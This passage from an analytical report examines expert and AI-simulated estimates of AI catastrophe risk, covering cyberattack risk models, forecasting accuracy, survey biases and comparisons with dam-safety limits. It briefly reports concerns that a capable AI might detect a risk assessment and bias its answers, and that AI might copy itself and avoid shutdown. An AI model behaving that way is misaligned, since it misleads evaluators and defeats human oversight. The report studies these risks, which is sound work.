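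average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the damage from an attack without AI is most likely to be $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $21 million, with an average of $5 million. If a simulated expert estimating the damage with AI keeps the most likely value at $2 million but narrows the range to $1–3 million, the average falls to $2 million. AI would seem to have reduced the damage by 60%, even though the most likely value is the same.

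The researchers also modelled AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, which raised expected damage significantly further. According to the simulated experts, late-2025 AI could not yet help much with sophisticated attacks to sabotage large infrastructure, but AI able to solve every task probably could. Today's models are far more capable than those of late 2025, so the lower-capability setting is out of date.

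AI made different attacks worse in different ways. For data theft, late-2025 AI increased the number of attacks but not the chance that each would succeed. For ransomware against large companies, it increased the chance of success, but the simulated experts expected smaller ransoms.

Murray and colleagues show the size of each increase only in charts and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The estimates are very uncertain. In the model based on human experts, a few very high totals raised the average so much that more than three-quarters of the simulated totals were below it. The range also widened as the assumed AI became more capable.

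In an earlier SaferAI study of a single step, the creation of malicious software, experts assumed a 25% chance of success without AI. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, put the same questions to AI models. For AI able to solve the hardest task in the study, the average estimates of two human groups and two AI models ranged from 38% to 82%, an increase of 13 to 57 percentage points.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* gives the best published estimates of the total damage from one kind of attack, worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. When cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters in a 2025 pilot survey assumed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite attack tools, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage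 rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. A worm that caused $10 billion in damage would still be well below the Delphi panel's $100 billion threshold.

### How simulated experts compared with human ones

Human and simulated experts both estimated the values in the model of ransomware attacks on small companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

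These gaps multiply, so if the simulated experts' estimates of two quantities are each 70% lower, their total is 9% of the human experts' total (0.3 × 0.3). This helps explain why the human experts' estimate of the increase in damage was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. The other eight models may therefore understate how much AI increases the damage.

Simulated experts also made logical errors. For some parts, they expected a more capable AI system to help attackers less than a weaker one, although the stronger system could do everything the weaker one could. Human experts made mistakes too. One gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they had ignored the figure in the briefing.

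Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with two other AI models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's report on the nine attacks. Again, the simulated experts' estimates were close to the human experts' for probabilities and further away for quantities.

Lorenz and Fritz could explain one of the gaps. When asked about ransom payments in attacks with AI, the simulated experts gave figures below the briefing's figure for attacks without AI. In the briefing, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000. The researchers wanted estimates of the amount per paying victim, but most of the simulated experts had started from the average over all victims, $165,000. Once Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability, and Claude Opus 4.1's were up to 1.7 times the median.

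Saeri and colleagues could not have gone back to 272 people each time they found an ambiguous question. Simulated experts make such problems easy to find and fix, which may be their best use for now.

Simulated experts are a poor substitute for a varied panel, though, because five roles played by one AI model are closer to one opinion than to five. When Lorenz and Fritz gave the same model different roles, its first answers differed by an average of only 2.4 percentage points, and by 0.5 points after the simulated experts had seen a summary of each other's views. Switching to a different model changed the answers more, by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 points after the summary.

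Agreement with human experts also doesn't show that an estimate is right. In the earlier study of malicious software, the two human groups differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 was only 5 points from one group, so it must have disagreed with the other. Lorenz and Fritz also tested AI models on questions with known answers, asking them to predict how often various AI systems succeed at cybersecurity tasks. The two leading models were wrong by an average of about 4 to 6 points. This shows that they can estimate AI systems' test scores, but not that they can predict what criminals will do with AI.

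### What one safeguard would do

Murray and colleagues did not estimate the effect of any mitigation. They assumed that attackers could get around an AI model's safety measures, or use an open model without any, and that defenders would not improve their defences. Their results are therefore closer to the Delphi panel's business-as-usual scenario than to its scenario with pragmatic mitigations.

However, the method makes it easy to add a safeguard. In this invented example, AI helps criminals attack small companies, and a safeguard then halves their chance of getting into a company's network.

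| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Chance of getting in | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of avoiding detection | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of completing the attack | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Overall chance of success | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
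| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $108 million | $54 million |

Halving the value at any one stage halves the expected damage. The safeguard prevents $54 million of damage a year, so it would be worth buying if it cost less than that per year. But damage is still 2.7 times what it was without AI, because the safeguard doesn't affect the increases in the number of groups, the number of attempts or the damage per attack.

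The safeguard would do less if criminals had another way in. Suppose the 80% comes from two independent routes, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 50% of the time:

1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%

If the safeguard halves only the first route, to 30%, the chance of getting in is:

1 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 65%

Expected damage then falls to about $88 million, a cut of 19% instead of 50%.

Criminals may also change their behaviour. If the safeguard halved the chance of getting in but each group made 50% more attempts to compensate, damage would be $81 million. If a third of the groups instead gave up because fewer attacks succeeded, damage would be $36 million. To estimate a safeguard's effect properly, experts would have to say which response they expected, but SaferAI's models include neither.

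SaferAI's researchers suggest extending the models to include the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to a capable AI system. Researchers could then estimate how much damage developers would prevent by making their safety measures harder to bypass.

### Missing scenarios and linked steps

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to describe what still makes such models unreliable. Several of its authors, including Murray, work at SaferAI, which means many of these criticisms come from people who build the models.

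The first problem is that a model covers only the scenarios someone thought to include. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but general-purpose AI has far more uses and could enable attacks nobody has imagined. Workshop participants therefore thought that many current models may give only a lower bound on the total risk, which can show that a danger is serious but not that an AI system is safe.

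Steps may also depend on each other. An AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at others. SaferAI's models estimate the chance of success at each stage given that the attacker has passed the previous one, but they treat the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success, even though more people would probably try an easier attack.

Links between the parts also affect the uncertainty. Suppose each of four parts could be twice or half the best guess. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel out, and the result will usually be within a factor of four of the estimate. If all four errors are in the same direction, the result could be off by a factor of 16. Estimating every link would require much more work, because a model with 5 parts has 10 pairs and one with 10 parts has 45.

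Few people know enough about both AI and cybersecurity to estimate these links, or even the individual parts. AI-simulated experts could fill the gap, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this would be circular, since AI would be estimating the risks of AI. A more capable system might also detect that it was being used in a risk assessment and bias its answers.

The most serious problem is that almost nobody has tested the models against real events. There are no past AI catastrophes to check them against, and SaferAI had not yet compared its cyberattack models with incident data when it published its summary. Researchers can at least test individual steps, for example by comparing a model's estimate for novices with the results of a randomised trial like Active Site's.

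SaferAI's models also describe average damage, which is a poor guide to catastrophe. A 1% chance of a $10 billion attack and a certain loss of $100 million have the same expected damage, but only the first could be a disaster. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates total damage when much of it comes from rare, extreme attacks, and recommend modelling those attacks separately.

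### Whether to ask about the steps or the total

A commenter on SaferAI's summary thought it would be more accurate to skip the steps and ask cybersecurity experts directly how much damage a new AI model would cause. The experts could then allow for things the risk models leave out, such as a surge in attacks once they became profitable, or emergency action by governments if losses grew. If experts agree about the steps but disagree about the total, he argued, their disagreement is merely hidden in assumptions that the risk model's designers chose.

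A member of the SaferAI team replied that experts found narrow questions easier, and that a broad question might lead each expert to imagine a different scenario. Some older research also suggests that people estimate more accurately when they break a question down. But he accepted that errors in combining the steps might cancel out this advantage, and hoped to compare the results of both approaches.

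The Delphi study supports both step-by-step estimates and overall judgements. Its members interpreted broad questions in very different ways, as SaferAI would expect. But they also thought of dangers that a list of attack stages would leave out, such as commercial pressure to release unsafe models. Asking the same experts for both kinds of estimate would show where a model's assumptions conflict with their overall judgement.

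### What a decision-maker can learn from the steps

A step-by-step model shows where the damage comes from, unlike the Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. This can help a government decide whether to spend money on preventing attacks or on recovering from them. If AI mainly increases the number of data thefts, for example, measures that deter criminals or disrupt their operations may be a better investment than ones that make each theft harder.

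The priorities can change as AI improves. In the human experts' ransomware model, attackers without AI faced a bigger obstacle in gaining higher access rights than in moving through the network. With late-2025 AI, moving through the network was the bigger obstacle. A company that plans its defences around today's obstacles may therefore be protecting the wrong stage a year later.

Models built this way are also easier to update. If a new AI system solves harder benchmark tasks, researchers can look up the experts' answers for that level of ability without assembling the panel again.

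Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give widely different estimates of the total damage but rank two safeguards in the same order by how much damage each would prevent. That would be enough to choose between the safeguards, but not to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Why power centralisation and inequality are harder to model

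The risk from ransomware can be estimated step by step because each attack has a beginning, a series of stages and a victim who loses a measurable sum. Power centralisation lacks these features, so nobody can count the attempts per year or work out from past cases how often each one succeeds. There is also no agreed way to put a price on the loss of democratic control.

A member of MIT's Delphi panel noted that power can also reinforce itself, but SaferAI's models can't represent such feedback loops. SaferAI represents each attack as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every arrow leads from a cause to an effect and no path leads back to its starting point. Researchers could add a separate copy of each cause for every year to represent loops, but they would then have many more numbers to estimate.

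Inequality and unemployment are easier to measure, but they result from millions of decisions by employers, workers and governments, so an economic model suits them better than a list of stages that one attacker must pass. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks such as labour market disruption, and Jackson and colleagues left job losses out of their study. The method is therefore of little use for two of the five risks that the Delphi panel still put above 10% with mitigations. It suits cyberattacks best, but there is still no published estimate of how much any safeguard against them would help.

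## How accurate expert estimates have been, and what biases them

Forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 can't be scored until then, but many of the shorter-term forecasts that experts and superforecasters have made about AI can be scored now. On the whole, they underestimated progress.

### How the 2022 tournament's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate on these questions, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

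Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to the results that AI systems actually achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
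| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These results all came from the same few years of rapid progress, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

The forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 600,000 tonnes that year, and superforecasters expected 320,000. The machines captured about 10,000 tonnes.

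The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The two groups' tie in overall accuracy may therefore depend on which questions the organisers asked.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about unlikely events, which did not happen. Predicting no change would also be correct for AI catastrophes until the first one occurred.

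Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which supports asking many people. This result supports the Delphi panel's figures less strongly because they are means.

The organisers found no clear link between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk, although they had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. The results so far are no reason to prefer the experts' higher estimates or the superforecasters' lower ones. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists by then. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

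### Later forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters were still underestimating AI progress two years later. Most participants in the biological-risk study by Williams and colleagues expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of their answers. AI had probably also achieved strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, a second ability in the study.

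Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September.

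The largest error Todd reports is in a forecast about mathematics. In December 2024, the median answer among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math problems, until about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI advancing to superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

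### Why faster progress need not mean more harm

Experts who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate its dangers, because a forecast of harm depends on both how soon AI will gain an ability and how much damage will follow. If experts expect an ability too late but overestimate the damage it will do, the two errors can cancel out.

Suppose an expert gives AI a 20% chance of gaining some skill in biology by next year. They put the annual risk of a deadly epidemic at 0.2% without the skill and 1.5% with it. Their overall forecast is:

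(0.8 × 0.2%) + (0.2 × 1.5%) = 0.46%

If AI then gains the skill, the expert's forecast should rise to 1.5%. But if laboratory trials also show that the skill helps attackers less than expected, and the risk with the skill is only 0.4%, the original forecast was slightly too high, even though the expert underestimated AI's capabilities.

Something similar may have happened in biology, where forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak after the Active Site trial found no clear benefit to novices from using AI.

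Economic forecasts also show that people can be surprised by what AI can do and still predict its effects correctly. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and were right.

The errors give people whose low risk estimates relied on slow progress more reason to revise than people who expected fast progress but trusted society's defences. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, said that sceptics in the institute's 2023 debate gave roughly a 1% chance that testers would find, by 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If testers did find this, the sceptics' estimate of existential risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

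The Delphi panel answered in autumn 2025, so its members could take account of o3 and the Olympiad result but not the advances of 2026.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks since the survey

The panel gave weapons and cyberattacks one of its two highest estimates, and cyberattacks have since become more common. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. In its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the agency advised organisations on how to defend against "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them.

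Developers built these tools for security testing. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that criminals now run them cheaply, using open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The tools work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and learn from failures immediately. Attackers reportedly used one of them, Artex, against the European Commission in October.

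This confirms the fear of several panel members that AI would reduce the skill and time attackers need. But the agency said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. That fits the view of the American security specialists who expected AI mainly to exploit existing weaknesses, and gives less support to panel members who feared methods that defenders had never encountered.

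The NCSC's statement does not show how much damage the attacks have caused. Some of an increase in attacks that use AI could come from criminals who have switched tools without stealing any more. Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. AI was also helping defenders, and the developers of Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

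A forecasting question tests accuracy more precisely. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. An outage of two hours or a loss of more than $1 million could count as disruption. The 67 participants' final combined forecast was 4%, and no such attack happened.

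The result offers limited reassurance, even though the loss threshold was 100,000 times lower than the Delphi panel's $100 billion. The attack had to involve AI substantially, and a government, security company or similar body had to link it to a state, so an attack by criminals would not have counted, however costly. The question also closed two months before the rise that the NCSC reported. The result is weak evidence about the forecasters' skill, because someone who had said 1% or 15% would also have expected the answer to be no.

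The NCSC expects worse and warns, in the headline of *Cyber chief* (2026), of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Such an attack could still fall far short of the panel's threshold.

### What a quiet year can show

Suppose a reader thinks that the five-year risk of catastrophe from cyberattacks and weapons is either 21%, as the panel estimated, or 2%, and considers the two equally plausible. If the risk is constant, a year without a catastrophe has a 95.4% chance under the first estimate and a 99.6% chance under the second. After one quiet year, the reader's confidence in the panel's estimate should fall only slightly:

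0.954 / (0.954 + 0.996) = 49%

Confidence in the panel's estimate would still be 45% after five years without a catastrophe, but a catastrophe would raise it to 91%. Having no catastrophe by 2030, the most likely outcome, would therefore be only weak evidence against the estimate, even if it were ten times too high.

Checking the panel's estimates for all 24 risks together would be a stronger test only if the risks were largely independent. It would be quicker to check the probabilities the panel gave for the lower levels of the severity scale, because "substantial" and "severe" harms happen more often.

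The 21% estimate is conditional on business as usual, so it can't be tested if governments and companies adopt serious new safeguards. The estimates with mitigations can likewise be tested only if those mitigations are adopted. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well this skill carries over to conditional ones. A good record on traditional questions is therefore weak support for anyone's estimate of what safeguards would achieve.

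### Whether worried people answer more often

People who fear AI have more reason to spend hours on a survey about its dangers. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts said they had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%), so those who remained were unusually committed.

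In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that selection bias begins long before any survey. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably conclude that it might do enormous harm. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a similar bias among forecasters, whose community overlaps with effective altruism. The tournament gives only limited support to their suspicion about forecasters, because few of its superforecasters had attended effective altruism meetups and their risk estimates were low.

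Nonresponse could have biased the Delphi panel's estimates a lot or hardly at all. About one in five of the people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey. If those who answered gave a risk 21% on average and the other four-fifths would have said 5%, the average for everyone invited would have been about 8%. If the others would have said 20%, the average would have barely changed.

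People may have become worried about AI risks by studying them, so their worry is not itself evidence of bias. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had hardly considered the subject gave the same median estimate as the rest, which suggests that self-selection does not fully explain the worry there. The Delphi researchers could not make this comparison because they sought people who had studied AI's harms.

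### Specialists rating their own field

Members of the Delphi panel rated only the risks they said they knew about. A specialist may exaggerate a danger after years of studying it, or may have chosen the field because the danger seemed great. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that experts might be biased towards high estimates, and that superforecasters might know too little about the subject.

The resolved questions suggest that the bias is real in some fields. Experts overestimated both climate technologies described above by more than superforecasters did. Experts also had high expectations for AI, but progress exceeded them. Specialists may tend to expect their own field to change the world, but in AI this tendency has so far made their forecasts of progress more accurate.

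A field-wide bias would raise all the Delphi estimates, but it would change their order only if some groups of specialists were more biased than others. Weapons and cyberattacks, at least, also came first when the whole panel chose its top concerns.

### How the form of the question changes the answer

The wording of a question appears to affect estimates greatly. In a public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction was reportedly 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. The two versions also gave different examples of unlikely events, so the response format may not explain the whole difference.

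People tend to see 1% as a very small number when they answer in percentages, although it would be an alarming chance of extinction. With odds, they tend to think of lotteries and lightning. The choice of format probably affected the tournament's participants less, because many experts already had a considered view and superforecasters often work with probabilities. But an effect thousands of times smaller could still change an estimate severalfold. Karger accepts that researchers do not yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events.

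The Delphi survey may have had a related problem. Members divided 100 points among five levels of harm, so a member who had no idea what to expect and split them evenly would give catastrophe a 20% chance. If a quarter of the members did this and everyone else gave catastrophe no chance, the average would still be 5%. None of the panel's 24 estimates fell below 5%, even with mitigations.

The average estimates differ between risks and fell when experts assumed mitigations, which suggests that experts did not simply split their points evenly. All 24 risks used the same format, so the format can't easily explain why experts gave dangerous capabilities a higher estimate than false information. Wording is a bigger reason to doubt the size of the estimates than the ranking of the risks.

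Researchers can report sound answers in misleading ways. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's first report, since corrected, presented the share of panellists expected to choose each scenario as the probability of that scenario. Nobody can recover the experts' actual probabilities from their answers.

### Pressure to agree

Delphi members saw a chart of the group's answers before they revised their own. Some may have moved towards the group because its arguments were good, and others because they disliked being outliers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risk of conformity grows as evidence becomes scarcer, since people have little else to guide them. They also warn that the tournament's published medians may now serve as a starting point for every later forecast.

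The tournament does not show strong conformity. Its participants spent months trying to persuade each other, and the scoring of long-term questions rewarded them for predicting other people's answers, yet *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports large disagreements and "minimal convergence". The Delphi study offered no such reward, and its members still disagreed sharply about catastrophe after three rounds.

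Pressure to agree could have lowered the Delphi panel's average estimates, depending on what the experts moved towards. Suppose three experts give 2%, 10% and 60%, an average of 24%. If each moves halfway towards the median of 10%, their answers become 6%, 10% and 35%, and the average falls to 17%. If each instead moves halfway towards the average, their answers become 13%, 17% and 42%, and the average stays at 24%.

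Delphi answers end up closer together if members copy each other, or if members with unusual views are more likely to stop after the first round. Either makes the group look more certain than it was. The 95% intervals around the Delphi averages treat each expert's answer as a separate piece of evidence, so they are too narrow if members copied each other. Selective dropout could also make them too narrow.

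### The case against using these probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI, because nobody can justify those estimates to a sceptic.

They consider three ways to justify a probability. One is to count similar events, as insurers do with car accidents. Possible comparisons for AI include animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but none of them shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

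Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand how the frequency of impacts falls with size. AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions, for which there is no comparable theory.

That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record isn't enough reason to trust it, because ordinary records can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always states it, and the other does too, except when it is below 1%, when they say 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the second forecaster misstates the probability of only one event in a hundred, and by less than one percentage point.

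The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better on this measure. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, it would take about a hundred million. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% if the event happens, so cautious forecasters have an incentive to err on the high side.

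Finally, they argue that a government that restricts what people can do, for example by banning open AI models, owes those people reasons they could accept. "A group of experts said 10%" is not such a reason if the experts can't explain the number. Officials may also interpret the number differently from how the experts meant it. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%, which astonished many specialists.

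Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. They accept forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which can be checked against what happens.

### How strong the argument is

The calculation about track records proves less than it seems to. It requires so many forecasts because the two forecasters answer different questions, nearly all of which have nothing to do with rare events. A test of only rare events would need far fewer. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and their forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens (0.99^300). Researchers could use such a test to find people who exaggerate small risks. They would still have to assume that skill at forecasting, say, rare accidents carries over to AI, so the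 first objection, the lack of similar events, still applies.

This problem also affects the Delphi panel's estimates less, because its highest figures are far above 1%. If the true probability is 20%, a forecaster who says 20% has about a 95% chance of outscoring one who says 10% after roughly 170 independent events. But there won't be 170 independent chances of an AI catastrophe by 2030, so forecasters would again have to be tested on other subjects.

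Some of the panel's risks also have better evidence than human extinction does. Economists can count losses from cybercrime, and new cyberattacks resemble earlier ones. The argument applies more strongly to power centralisation and misalignment, whose worst outcomes have few precedents.

Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful even for unique events. Hickman argues that numbers make forecasters accountable, because others can see who was right about AI progress, and that numbers can complement scenarios and verbal predictions. But so far we have not been able to use forecasters' accuracy about AI progress to decide whose risk estimates to believe.

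Karger's defence is more persuasive. Officials who debate AI policy already assume that the risks are or are not large enough to matter, but they seldom say how large they think the risks are. Publishing estimates lets people see where they disagree. Economists have collected forecasts of inflation and growth since the 1960s partly for this purpose. Karger concedes that there is less evidence so far that personal forecasts of this kind are useful, and that a policymaker can act more easily on an analyst's explanation than on a number from strangers.

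That concession suggests that expert panels are more useful for their reasoning than for their numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor want published forecasts to include a clear account of the process and evidence, and consider survey averages misleading without one. The Delphi study partly does this, because its researchers published their method and a selection of members' reasons. A reader who rejects the 21% figure can still examine the argument that AI agents will help unskilled criminals, which the events of autumn 2026 support.

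A reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if the probabilities are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary. If so, policies should work reasonably well whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, but that is a principle about government and does not make a low estimate more accurate than a high one.

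Another commenter argued that it is harder to define "doing nothing" for AI than for climate policy. In climate policy the meaning is fairly clear, because a company that emits carbon dioxide has little commercial reason to stop. But AI companies already have commercial reasons to make their systems reliable and controllable, since customers want products that do what they ask. A world with more capable AI and no extra effort on safety may therefore be unrealistic. The Delphi panel's business-as-usual scenario allows for existing practices, but the panelists still had to guess how much safety work companies would do anyway as their systems improved. An expert who underestimated that work would have overstated both the original risk and the benefit of adding mitigations.

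## Whether the estimates show that the risks are intolerable

Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would probably trigger compulsory safeguards. The panel estimated that five risks would stay above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations, so Saeri and colleagues call for much stronger action. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, said in MIT Sloan's announcement of the study that the nuclear power and aviation industries would not tolerate risks of that size.

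Both documents that the researchers cite for this claim are about American dams. One is the *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) of the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western United States.

### How the dam-safety limits work

The bureau's engineers describe each way a dam could fail as a chain of events. In one example, water seeps through cracked rock under the dam, carries soil away and eventually undermines the crest. The engineers multiply the probabilities of the steps, as in SaferAI's cyberattack models, and estimate how many people the flood would kill.

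The limit is lower for failures that would kill more people. The last column compares each limit with a 10% risk over five years, which is about 2.1% a year.

| Deaths if the dam fails | Yearly limit for one dam | How many times higher 2.1% is |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 210 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 2,100 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 21,000 |

About 0.9% of Americans die each year from all causes, so a dam at the first limit adds little to the risk of death that people living below it already face. The bureau goes no lower than 1 in a million because it thinks money is better spent on riskier dams.

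These ratios exaggerate the gap, because each limit applies to one dam and the panel's estimates cover the whole world. If the bureau had 360 separate dams, each exactly at the 1-in-10,000 limit, the chance of at least one failure in five years would be about 16%, so the bureau could meet its guidelines and still face more than a 10% chance of a dam failure. For the deadliest failures, where the limit is 1 in a million per dam, the combined chance would be only 0.18%. A 10% chance of a million deaths from AI would be about 55 times that.

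The Bureau of Reclamation also does not treat its limits as automatic triggers. Engineers must make a written case that covers the dam's design, condition and performance, and they can decide not to strengthen a dam above the limit or to strengthen one below it. The bureau adds that it is not making a wider claim in its guidelines about what risks society should accept.

A British framework is closer to what Saeri and colleagues describe. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 policy document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. It rules out an activity with an unacceptable risk, whatever the benefits, unless someone can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. For a large industrial site, the risk of an accident that kills at least 50 people is intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in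 5,000 a year. A 2.1% risk is about 100 times that, although HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

HSE also has a limit for individuals, which AI might well stay within. A member of the public should not face more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year from a danger that others impose. A 2.1% yearly chance of a million deaths, spread evenly over 8 billion people, gives each person a yearly risk of about 1 in 380,000. The argument that the risk is intolerable therefore depends on how many people would die at once. HSE said in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its since-withdrawn guidance on major industrial hazards, that it did not enforce reductions in risks that were a concern only because many people could die at once.

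### Deaths and financial losses

All these limits concern deaths, but a catastrophe on the panel's scale could be purely financial. The Bureau of Reclamation began to give more weight to costly incidents that kill no one after February 2017, when damage to a spillway at Oroville Dam in California led to the evacuation of more than 180,000 people. The dam held, but reconstruction cost over $1 billion. The bureau now compares such incidents by likelihood and cost, but it has no numerical limit for them. It accepts that it may sometimes have to pay for the damage afterwards.

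A 10% chance of losing $100 billion therefore can't exceed any limit in these guidelines. People also already put up with losses on that scale for the sake of the internet, where cybercrime costs roughly $500 billion a year.

The argument that the risks are intolerable is strongest for AI-enabled weapons, which could plausibly kill a million people. It is weaker for false information and unemployment, where a catastrophe would more likely be financial.

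### Objections to the comparison

Like the panel's percentages, most of the probabilities the Bureau of Reclamation assigns to dams are expert judgements. Its engineers often start at 50% and move up or down as they list reasons for and against. But they are judging physical events at a particular dam, which they can inspect. A facilitator also challenges unreasonable answers and generally gives outliers less weight, whereas every answer counted equally in the panel's Delphi averages. The bureau thinks its estimates remain useful if they are wrong by a factor of two or three, but the panel's could be wrong by much more.

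The comparison also leaves out AI's benefits. HSE notes that electricity kills people every year but saves many more, for example by powering life-support machines. A 2.1% yearly chance of a million deaths averages 21,000 deaths a year. The forecasting panel's median expert expected about 1.1 million fewer deaths from three infectious diseases in 2050 under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. If an AI disaster killed a million people at most, the benefits could easily be greater. If it killed 100 million, the average would rise to 2.1 million deaths a year.

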